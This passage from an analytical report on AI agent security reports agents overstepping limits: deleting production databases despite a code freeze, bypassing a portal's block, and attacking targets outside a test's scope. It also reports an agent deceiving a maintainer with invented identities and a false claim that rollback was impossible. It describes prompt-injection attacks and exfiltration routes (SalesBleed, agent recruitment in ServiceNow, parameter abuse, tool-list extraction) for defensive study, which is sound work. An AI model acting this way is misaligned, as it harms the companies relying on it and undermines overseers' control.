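Zenity returned to the same lead form in 2026 and found a way past Trusted URLs. It reported its findings to Salesforce on 1 June and published them on 24 September under the name SalesBleed.

The attack began like ForcedLeak. An outsider submitted a lead, the lead became an ordinary record, and an employee later asked Agentforce to process it. The request went to a subagent for general CRM work, which already had a tool called Query Records. In Zenity's test environment, the subagent could use this tool on accounts (records of existing customers) as well as leads. The attacker had planted instructions in the lead to fetch company names and deal sizes. According to Poireault, Zenity stressed that the attacker could have requested anything within the tool's reach, including contacts.

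An agent that answers questions about customers needs a tool that queries customer records, so a list of the tools it called would have looked normal. Only the records it requested would have shown that something was wrong. The employee had asked about one lead, so the query for accounts went beyond the task.

It is less clear whether the theft also exceeded the employee's rights. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the agent could reach other records within the limits of the user's permissions. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, writes that the agent used legitimate permissions given to the agent itself. The difference matters because the theft would be limited to what the employee who asked may see only if the agent used that employee's permissions.

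Zenity got the data out by exploiting errors in the filter meant to remove untrusted addresses. Antipov reports that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and special sequences of characters. The agent could therefore still write an image address that contained CRM data, and the browser sent that data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. Agentforce could then show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the data had already been sent.

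Poireault describes the data as leaving through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a web address. Before a browser loads an image, it must look up the domain name, and that lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Data placed in the name can therefore escape even if the image never loads.

A second exit went through Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack automatically contacts the address of a link in a message so that it can show a preview, and this request carried the data out as soon as the link appeared. (A further flaw let the agent post phishing messages in Slack, which Salesforce has since addressed by naming the sender and requiring confirmation.)

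The planted lead also stayed in the CRM system after the first attempt. Antipov notes that every new request about the lead gave its text another chance to work, so the attacker lost nothing when an attempt failed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce |
| 18 or 19 August | Salesforce's repair of the URL filter was in place (Poireault gives the 18th as the date of the repair, Antipov and 三村 give the 19th as the date of its confirmation) |
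| 20 August | Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now identified who had initiated them |
| 21 September | Zenity confirmed the remaining repairs |
| 24 September | Zenity published its report |

Salesforce took about eleven weeks on the URL filter, compared with six weeks from Noma's report to the introduction of Trusted URLs. 三村 reports that SalesBleed has no CVE number, the identifier public databases use to list a vulnerability, and that no public material confirms real abuse. He also notes that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and was never designed to prevent prompt injection.

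The URL control failed in 2025 because the browser enforced a list with an outdated entry, and in 2026 because the filter missed some addresses it should have removed. Salesforce could fix both problems with ordinary programming and maintenance, but it has no comparable fix for the earlier step, in which the model reads a description field and acts on it.

### Recruiting a second agent

In the Salesforce attacks, one agent had both access to the data and a way to send it out. Splitting the work among several agents, each with only a few tools, may not prevent such attacks. When AppOmni's Costello tested this kind of arrangement in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents, he found that an agent with modest tools could enlist a more powerful one. AppOmni published the experiment in November 2025, before it disclosed BodySnatcher.

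Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He also created an ordinary user with very few permissions.

| Participant | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Low-privileged user | create tickets, but not read those of other users |
| Administrator | read the protected ticket and use both agents |
| Agent for categorizing incidents | read incident tickets and summarize them |
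| Agent for managing records | read, create and update records in ServiceNow's task tables, which include tickets |

The low-privileged user targeted a ticket they couldn't open because ServiceNow's access control lists, the rules on who may read which record, blocked them. The user created a second ticket and wrote instructions in its description. Before doing its original job, the agent had to copy the protected ticket's description into the user's own ticket. If it couldn't do this alone, it could look for another agent that could help.

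Nothing happened until the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the description and treated the copying as part of its task, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. It needed help to write to a ticket, which two background components of Now Assist arrange. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks, and when it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. Here the record management agent had the necessary tools. The contents of the protected ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them.

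The attacker got the data out through their own ticket, which the administrator's agent could write to and the attacker could read. This required no web address, image or email, so a filter on outgoing addresses would not have stopped it.

The access control lists also worked as designed. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, and an administrator may read the protected ticket. The copying stayed within the administrator's rights, but it was an escalation beyond the task, because the administrator had asked the agent to categorize a ticket. It also let the ticket's author get around a limit on their own rights, as the compiler did for the user at Tymshare.

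The split between the agents did little to contain the damage. The intersection rule limits an agent that works alone to the rights it shares with the user. When it can recruit others, the limit becomes

*reachable rights = user's rights ∩ (first agent's rights ∪ second agent's rights ∪ …)*

where ∪ means everything that belongs to at least one of the sets. Each agent that joins the team can widen the part in brackets. With an administrator as the user, the other part excludes very little, so the attacker can reach nearly everything the team can do. If an employee without access to the protected ticket had started the conversation, the same instructions should have failed when an agent tried to read it.

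Some of the more complex instructions Costello tried led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. This is more serious than a copied ticket, because the attacker would keep the new rights and no longer need the agent to use them. AppOmni mentions this variant only briefly, without the set-up details it gives for the copied ticket. In a system with outgoing email, Costello could also send the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni concludes that the possible damage depends on the tools of all the agents in the team.

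### The three default settings

Now Assist agents can find one another without anyone placing them in a common workflow. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery. AppOmni names three settings that make it possible, all of them on by default at the time:

1. The language model supports agent discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
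2. The agents belong to the same team. Now Assist automatically groups agents that a company deploys to the same virtual agent, often without the company realizing it.
3. The agents are discoverable. Now Assist marks each agent this way when someone publishes it to a channel.

An administrator who publishes a harmless ticket reader and later adds a record editor to the same channel connects the two without deciding to. AppOmni says most users, and even platform administrators, don't know the components behind the connection exist.

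AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams and limiting each agent to what a particular job requires. An agent that only reads tickets would then be unable to get another agent on its team to change them. This limits the damage, but AppOmni concedes that an attacker whose injection succeeds could still misuse the capabilities of the team's remaining agents.

### Intended behaviour or a flaw?

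Costello showed the attack to ServiceNow's security staff and sent them a draft of his article. They replied that the system was behaving as intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow then updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, and credited Costello and AppOmni. Discovery was still on by default when the AdExchanger article appeared in early 2026.

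In defense of ServiceNow's position, the product is meant to let agents cooperate, so that specialized agents can handle a large job together without each having to be good at everything. Costello's attack also didn't require a programming error. The administrator had the right to read both tickets, the agents had been given their tools on purpose, and customers could change all the relevant settings.

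Costello accepted that the feature is useful but wanted it to be opt-in, so that companies could decide whether their agents should find one another. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to involve a person, which he acknowledged would reduce the benefit of automation. AppOmni likewise writes that the attack succeeds only when tools run without a person's approval.

Costello has the better argument about the default. A company can hardly have accepted a risk if it doesn't know that its agents form a team, and an email to customers helps only those who read it and act on it. But if discovery were opt-in, companies that turned it on would still be exposed to the same attack. An opt-in setting also wouldn't help an administrator who asked the record management agent itself to process the planted ticket, since that agent can already read and update tickets without recruiting another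 agent.

### Has anyone used these attacks for crime?

All the attacks in this section are researchers' demonstrations, and no report of confirmed criminal use of any of them has come to light. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the vulnerabilities Capsule found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce were exploited "in practice". This seems to mean that the researchers made the attack work, since the entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, credits Capsule with discovering the flaws and names no criminal or victim.

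Criminals do go after data in Salesforce by other routes. Antipov mentions that the compromise of integrations made by the software company Gainsight endangered the data of many Salesforce customers in late 2025. He presents it as a more traditional risk of trusted connections between programs, and it didn't depend on an agent misreading a record.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. These attacks produce queries by a legitimate agent for a legitimate employee, so they may be harder to notice than a stolen password, which can show up as a login from an unusual place. The demonstrations don't show how common successful attacks would be, because the published accounts give no success rates and the researchers chose the agents, the wording and the employee's question. Noma and AppOmni both have a commercial interest in the subject, but Salesforce's repairs confirm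 that the flaws in its products were real.

A company can start checking whether it has been targeted by searching its own records, because planted text stays in a field until someone changes or deletes it. Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. AppOmni suggests comparing the task an agent received with the tools it then used. In the Now Assist experiment, this would have shown a request to categorize a ticket followed by an update to the ticket's description.

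## How can a permitted tool do harm through its parameters?

A company can limit an agent to the tools its work requires, but it still has to let the model fill in the parameters. The accounts-payable agent must be able to call `create_payment`, and the ERP system processes a call for 18,400 euros the same way as one for 1,840. Parameter abuse is harm done through the values in a call to a permitted tool. A capability gate doesn't stop such a call because it controls which tools an agent can use and doesn't check the values.

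### What a value can change

The table sorts parameter abuse by what the parameter's value changes. Two of the calls need tools the department didn't have before. `update_vendor` can edit any field in a supplier's record, and `run_query` sends the ERP database a query the model wrote.

| What changes | What the clerk asks for | What the agent calls |
|---|---|---|
| the record | the address of vendor 208 | `get_vendor` with 311, a freelancer whose bank details the clerk may not see |
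| the number of records | the address of vendor 208 | `get_vendor` with 200, then 201, and so on up to 299 |
| the field | a new phone number for vendor 212, which the company has blocked | `update_vendor` with 212, the phone number and the status "active" |
| the amount | payment of invoice 4417 | `create_payment` with 4417, 208 and 18,400 instead of 1,840 |
| the destination | the new bank account from vendor 208's letter | `update_vendor_bank` with 208 and an attacker's account |
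| the whole query | the total the company owes vendor 208 | `run_query` with a query for every vendor's bank account |

A rule about who may read which records can stop the call for vendor 311. It may not stop the batch, because the clerk could be entitled to open all hundred records. The only problem there is that the request needed just one. A list of the fields a tool may write would keep a phone number update from also unblocking the supplier.

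Rules of this kind don't help with a wrong amount or destination. A payment needs an amount, so the agent must be allowed to fill in the same field where the attacker's number would go. A cap would stop only the largest payments. To find the error, a person or program has to compare the value with what it should have been.

A free-form query can do everything else listed in the table. Its text determines which records the database returns, how many, and which fields they include. If the agent's database account can also write, the same text can change amounts and bank accounts. To the host, the query is a single parameter of type "text", which accepts almost any input.

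### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an experiment in which the security company's researchers abused parameters in two different ways. They built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio that served customers without an employee in between, and filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and credit card details. The agent worked on this file with three SharePoint actions:

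- "create item" booked a trip
- "get item" fetched a reservation by its number, so that the agent could send the customer a summary
- "update item" changed a reservation, for example its dates or the number of guests

A knowledge base held the prices of extras such as a spa day. Tenable chose the "get item" action over the similar "get items" so that a user could view only one reservation at a time. It also instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking, according to *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks* (Watson, 2025).

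The researchers first asked the agent what tools it had, but it didn't list them. They then reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed all its actions with a description of each.

Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25. The agent called "get item" once for each number and returned the results, including each customer's credit card details, in a single message. Tenable stresses that a straightforward request was enough for this step.

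Finally, the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip. Tenable had given it the update action so that customers could edit their travel details, but the same edit rights covered the price field. The agent changed the price from $1,000 to $0.

The credit cards were fake, and Tenable, which sells security for AI systems, built the agent and chose its permissions itself. Tenable doesn't report how many attempts failed. But the experiment didn't depend on a rare fault. Any employee can build a similar agent in Copilot Studio without programming, and without noticing that a tool for editing reservations can also edit prices.

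Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the vulnerability to how the agent interprets language, not to the platform's code. That explains only part of the vulnerability. A more careful model might have refused all these requests, but "update item" would still have been able to change the price.

### The two missing checks

The leaked card details and the free holiday came from different gaps. When the agent requested reservation 24, nothing outside the model checked whether it belonged to the person typing. This missing ownership check concerns which records a person can reach. Tenable's choice of "get item" limited how many records each call returned, but not how many calls could be made, and it didn't tie any call to a customer.

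The price change came from a missing field restriction, which concerns what a person can do within a record. Customers may change the dates of their own trips, but they may not set the price. Each check catches calls that the other lets through:

| Call by a customer who owns reservation 23 | With only an ownership check | With only a field restriction on updates |
|---|---|---|
| read reservation 24 | refused | runs |
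| change the dates of reservation 24 | refused | runs |
| set the price of reservation 23 to $0 | runs | refused |
| change the dates of reservation 23 | runs | runs |

Only the last of these calls is legitimate, so the company needs both checks. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if a company has to split or restructure its data to do so. It gives similar advice about read access, because an agent can't reveal card numbers in a store it can't access.

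The identity rule in the agent's instructions was meant to check ownership, but it was text that the model read along with the customer's messages, and SharePoint didn't enforce it. A travel company's customers wouldn't normally have their own SharePoint accounts, so SharePoint could check only the permissions of the account the agent used.

The requester had asked for other people's reservations and a lower price, so both thefts stayed within the task even though they exceeded the requester's rights.

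### The same gaps in web applications

Web developers have long dealt with both gaps. An insecure direct object reference occurs when an application looks up a record by a number in the user's request without checking whether that user may see it. The OWASP test in which someone changes an order number checks for much the same flaw. Mass assignment occurs when an application saves every field in a request. A form may offer only a name and an address, but a user can also change a price or an administrator setting by adding it to the request.

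The standard fixes are to have the server check ownership on every request and to keep a list of fields that users may change. Both would have worked for Tenable's travel agent, since neither depends on how the request was made.

The model makes these flaws easier to exploit. Someone attacking a website has to find the name of a hidden field and build a request that contains it. Tenable's agent described its own tools, turned an ordinary sentence into a valid call with the right field name, and repeated a call for each number in a range, so the attacker needed no technical knowledge of SharePoint.

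More importantly, a website's user usually chooses the values in a request, while an agent may take them from a supplier's invoice. Even if the invoice is false, an ownership check passes because the clerk using the agent is allowed to pay vendor 208. Fixes designed for web applications protect against dishonest users, but they do much less to protect an honest user whose agent has read false information.

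### Why the calls look normal

Suppose the text of invoice 4417 leads the agent to pay ten times the correct amount. The log shows `get_invoice`, `get_vendor` and `create_payment` in their usual order. Comparing the agent's task with the tools it used, as AppOmni suggests, would not detect the overpayment.

Checking the form of the values doesn't help much either. Each tool has a schema that specifies the type of each parameter, and the host can reject calls that don't fit it. The schema requires the amount to be a number, so 18,400 passes. European bank account numbers contain check digits that catch most typing errors, but an attacker's real account number has correct check digits too.

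Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, construct a case in which even the recipient is correct. A user asks an agent to split the cost of a team dinner by transferring half the total to a colleague. The agent looks up the transaction and calls the transfer tool, as it should. But an attacker has added a false correction to the transaction data, with a different total, so the agent sends the colleague half of the false total.

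If the dinner cost 240 euros and the false correction says 2,400, the colleague receives 1,200 euros instead of 120. The attacker's number never appears in the call, because the agent has divided it by two. A filter that searched the parameters for values copied from the planted text would miss it. (In this example an outsider gains nothing unless the colleague is in on the fraud. With an invoice, the motive is plainer, since the supplier who writes the text also receives the money.)

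The false correction can work without telling the agent to do anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual account of prompt injection, in which data is disguised as an instruction, is incomplete. In this attack, the agent carries out the user's instruction but uses untrusted data as a trusted parameter. A clerk who read the same false correction might make the same mistake, so making the agent more obedient to the user wouldn't solve the problem.

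The agent also can't ignore what it reads, because the user left it to look up the total. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. They reviewed 41 papers on defences against prompt injection and judged that 34 of the defences couldn't support these tasks, because those defences let the agent base decisions only on the user's own words.

AgentPI, a test built to measure this problem, has 200 cases in simulated banking, travel, office and chat systems. Forty of the cases manipulate a parameter, and another forty try to make the agent switch to a different tool. Eight defences were tested on it, including Progent, which enforces a policy on each tool call, and Melon, which tests whether a call serves the user's task. Progent and Melon both brought the success rate of the tool-switching attacks close to zero, but did little better than no defence against manipulated parameters.

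Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the defences checking whether an action is allowed, but not whether the reasoning behind it rests on true information. The evidence is narrow because they tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might be less likely to accept a correction in an odd place. But their explanation doesn't depend on the model. A policy that allows transfers to a colleague allows both 120 euros and 1,200 unless someone has written a rule about the amount.

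*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) starts from the related premise that a parameter's legitimacy depends on both its value and the source of the information behind it. By that standard, 1,200 euros is wrong because the total came from an entry that was not authorized to correct the transaction.

### When the tool asks for too much

In all these examples, the company owns the tool and someone else influences its inputs. An agent can also leak information by correctly filling in a parameter that an outside tool shouldn't have requested. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten language models as part of a larger set of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol.

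Researchers took working tools, such as one that looks up a medical article by its number, and added a parameter for the name of the language model making the call. The tool doesn't need this name to find an article. They counted the attack as successful if the agent had supplied the name, which they checked in the log of tool calls.

| Model | Share of attempts in which it supplied the extra value |
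|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.25% |

The attack's average success rate was 76.5 per cent, the highest of the benchmark's twelve attack types, which averaged 40.35 per cent overall. GPT-5 filled in the unnecessary parameter almost every time, but followed the planted instruction in only 0.33 per cent of attempts when a tool's output was disguised as a new message from the user. Zhang and colleagues point out that the parameter attack contains no explicit malicious instruction, so the model has little to detect as suspicious. The agents usually completed the user's task as well, and the user would have seen nothing wrong.

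The test shows that these models tended to supply whatever a tool's definition listed, whether or not the task needed it. The figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would pay a false amount, because the attacker controlled the tool and the leaked value was only the name of a model, which many companies wouldn't regard as a secret. A model might be less likely to give a customer's bank account details to an article search tool. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

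For the accounts-payable department, the equivalent would be an outside currency converter that asks for the supplier's name and bank account along with the amount. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the company removes the extra values before sending the call, the tool may reject it because a parameter is missing. The company would then have to refuse to use the tool or send it harmless substitute values.

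*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outside provider's description of a tool can also influence the values a model chooses for the tool's parameters.

### ERP agents

News coverage up to early October 2026 doesn't appear to document an attack on an ERP agent. The best-known attack demonstrations on business software target other systems, such as CRM in the SalesBleed attack that Poireault reported. SC Media's *3 ways to secure enterprise apps in the AI age*, a commentary on the security of SAP's ERP software, lists several serious attacks on SAP systems and calls them all "pre-AI". In one, a global manufacturer shut down its systems in September 2025 after a criminal group boasted of getting in through an SAP vulnerability.

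Criminals already target ERP systems, and attacks on their agents could go unreported. A company that pays a false invoice through an agent might record it as ordinary invoice fraud, and it has little reason to publish the details. Many of the agents are also very new. TechTarget's *SAP unveils agentic AI tools to partially automate ERP suite* (2026) reports that SAP announced 50 assistants coordinating 224 agents for finance, procurement and other work, with releases continuing until the end of the year. *Enterprise ERP AI Adoption Outpaces Security Readiness* (Underhill, 2026) covers an Onapsis report that finds companies adopting AI in ERP systems faster than they prepare to secure it. Onapsis sells security for those systems, which is a reason to read its finding with some care.

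SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said at the launch that the software checks a customer's identity and authorization rules before it shares an outcome. Depending on the company's rules, this check could keep the clerk's agent out of vendor 311's record, but it wouldn't catch a wrong amount that the clerk is allowed to pay.

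## Do agents exceed their task without an attacker?

The attacks described so far all need an outsider or a dishonest user, but agents with access to live systems have also deleted data that nobody asked them to delete. This had already happened by January 2026, when Ji and colleagues published a paper that assumes agents never escalate without an attacker. They assume this to limit the scope of their work and don't claim to have tested it.

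### Two deleted databases and an interrupted service

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, according to NDTV, the agent deleted data from the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder, during his 12-day experiment with it. The software was under a code freeze at the time, meaning nobody was allowed to change it. Tom's Hardware reproduces the agent's later statement that it had violated explicit instructions.

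The agent was working on software in development, but it also had access to the live database. The freeze was apparently only an instruction, and no technical control enforced it. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but Lemkin wrote in a post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't blame the customer. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

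In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributed the incident to "user error, not AI error". In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

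Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, quotes a senior AWS employee who described at least two production outages as small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

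The fullest record concerns PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, and came across a credential that didn't match.
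2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the production volume. This took nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version within days, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and he agrees with Crane about the call and the token. The token covered the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Crane complains that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that project tokens can be limited to one environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. He describes finer permissions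 only for outside applications that log in through OAuth, so Crane's complaint about operations seems to stand for ordinary tokens.

The other missing barrier was a delay. Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway warned of this in its documentation. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum.

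PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, and it now delays API deletions by 48 hours as well. The safeguards that helped PocketOS didn't cover another customer, who had erased data with a command inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway replied that those safeguards applied to the deletion of a whole volume, which was a different scenario.

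### Were these escalations?

Replit, Amazon and Railway each give an explanation of what happened that involves no planted text. The agents' credentials permitted their actions, so a check of the account's permissions would not have blocked the calls. At Replit and PocketOS, the agents went beyond their task. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume, which was not necessary to fix a credential in a test environment, and the Replit agent made changes after Lemkin had ruled out changes of any kind.

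Kiro is a weaker counterexample because the engineers had asked it to resolve a problem in the environment, and rebuilding an environment can be a legitimate repair. Neither Amazon nor the press coverage makes clear exactly what they asked for, so we can't tell whether the deletion belonged to the smallest set of calls the task required.

The request that reached Railway's API is much better evidence than the agent's "confession", to which Crane gives a lot of weight. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an answer afterwards from the conversation, and the answer may not describe what produced the call. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work.

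### Outside the scope of a test

In the summer of 2026, researchers observed similar behaviour in more detail, partly by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which an agent has to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents left the exercise and took 19 separate actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

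Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

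AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within its scope. But in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

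AISI published a more systematic test on 28 September 2026, this time entirely inside a simulation. It measured how often a model would complete a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others install, on targets outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, again with the cyber classifiers off:

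| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | none |

AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on targets in the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

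AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The figures also reflect both willingness and skill, because an attack counts only if the model completes it, and the models differ greatly in skill. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026), a later report on a pure capability test, reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may therefore come from greater ability.

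OpenAI reports that, across its own tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true, because AISI looked at one kind of violation in one kind of setting. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The Medicare portal

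In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. An agent requested information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the public health insurance scheme, and the portal blocked the request. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent bypassed the restriction and opened files that were not public.

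The portal held aggregated statistics. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company learned of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and wanted the investigation to establish why the government's systems had not detected the access.

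This was escalation beyond the requester's rights. At PocketOS the service accepted the agent's credential, but here a service refused the request and the agent worked around the refusal to get an answer. The investigation was still open when these reports appeared, and they don't explain how the agent got around the restriction, so it is hard to judge how strong the restriction was.

### How close is this to a company's own agent?

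AISI's tests resemble accounts-payable work the least, so their percentages can't be applied to invoice processing. The agents had a hacking task and knew hacking techniques would count as progress, and some of the filters that customers' models normally run with were off. AISI writes that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

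The Medicare agent was closer to enterprise use because many companies ask agents to look things up on websites, but it was still in training. Two of the three production incidents affected systems that customers depended on, and nobody had asked the agents to attack anything.

However, those deployments used coding agents, which had much more general tools than most business agents need. PocketOS's agent could read any file in the project and send any request to the internet, so a forgotten token was enough for it to exceed its task. An agent with only `get_invoice`, `get_vendor`, `update_vendor_bank` and `create_payment` can't search a disk for credentials.

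The agent can still use a tool it has to remove an obstacle. Suppose it also has the broader `update_vendor` tool, and a clerk asks it to pay an invoice from vendor 212, whom the company has blocked. The ERP system rejects the payment because the vendor isn't active, so the agent sets the vendor's status to "active" and tries again. The invoice is genuine and the clerk is honest, but the payment goes to a supplier the company had deliberately blocked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* describes a milder form of this tendency, in which agents use administrator tools they don't need.

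These incidents don't show how often agents exceed their task. Companies don't publish how many tasks their agents finish without trouble, and the news covers serious failures such as a deleted database, but not minor ones such as opening a record needlessly.

### The model or the permissions?

Amazon's position is that the permissions were wrong and the AI was incidental. Willison argues in a similar direction about AISI's incident: given open internet access and no classifiers, he finds the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising". Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes for Prisma, a maker of database software, and would have the software remove dangerous operations such as a reset command. (He is also announcing a version of Prisma that does this.)

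This argument has considerable merit. No model could have deleted PocketOS's data with a token that only managed web domains. But a misconfigured role only makes a deletion possible and doesn't explain why an agent would carry one out. Amazon's comparison with manual changes also omits a difference that Abdelwahab, whose company had every reason to make the same argument, describes well. Railway built its API for scripts and for engineers who knew why they were sending a request. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, which "can drift", so permissions that had been tolerable for years became dangerous once agents used the API.

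AISI's September test is the best evidence that the model matters, because the three models produced very different results in the same evaluation. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap, but the configuration is unlikely to explain it.

Damage needs both an attempt and an opening, so the two explanations don't exclude each other:

*P(damage) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and tries a destructive shortcut in one of every 10,000. With an unrestricted token, all five attempts a year succeed. A model half as likely to try would reduce that to two or three, and a token that can't delete anything would reduce it to none, whatever the model does. The company can't observe well how often the model tries such shortcuts, and can't change that much except by choosing another model. It has a good deal of control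 over what the token permits, so permissions deserve attention first even if the model is at fault.

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and puts off the question of the model's responsibility. He had chosen one of the strongest models on the market and written safety rules for it, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. He concludes that instructions to a model are advisory, and that enforcement has to be built into the API, the tokens and the code that carries out deletions. AISI reached a similar view about its own tests, saying that good containment should hold even if the model tests the boundaries.

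### One deletion, two causes

Many agent security products look for attacks. Ji and colleagues distinguish defences that use an additional model to detect attacks, such as LlamaFirewall, from defences that train the model itself to resist them, such as SecAlign. Both apply when an attacker has written instructions into a record, but no attacker was involved at PocketOS. The table compares the same call, the deletion of a production volume, with and without an attacker.

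| Control | Planted text leads the agent to delete | The agent deletes on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| detector for injected instructions | may catch the text | has nothing to detect |
| training to ignore instructions in data | may prevent the call | doesn't address the cause |
| written rule against deletions | the agent may break it | the agent may break it |
| token confined to the staging environment | the service refuses | the service refuses |
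| approval by a second person | that person can refuse | that person can refuse |
| delayed deletion | the company can reverse it | the company can reverse it |

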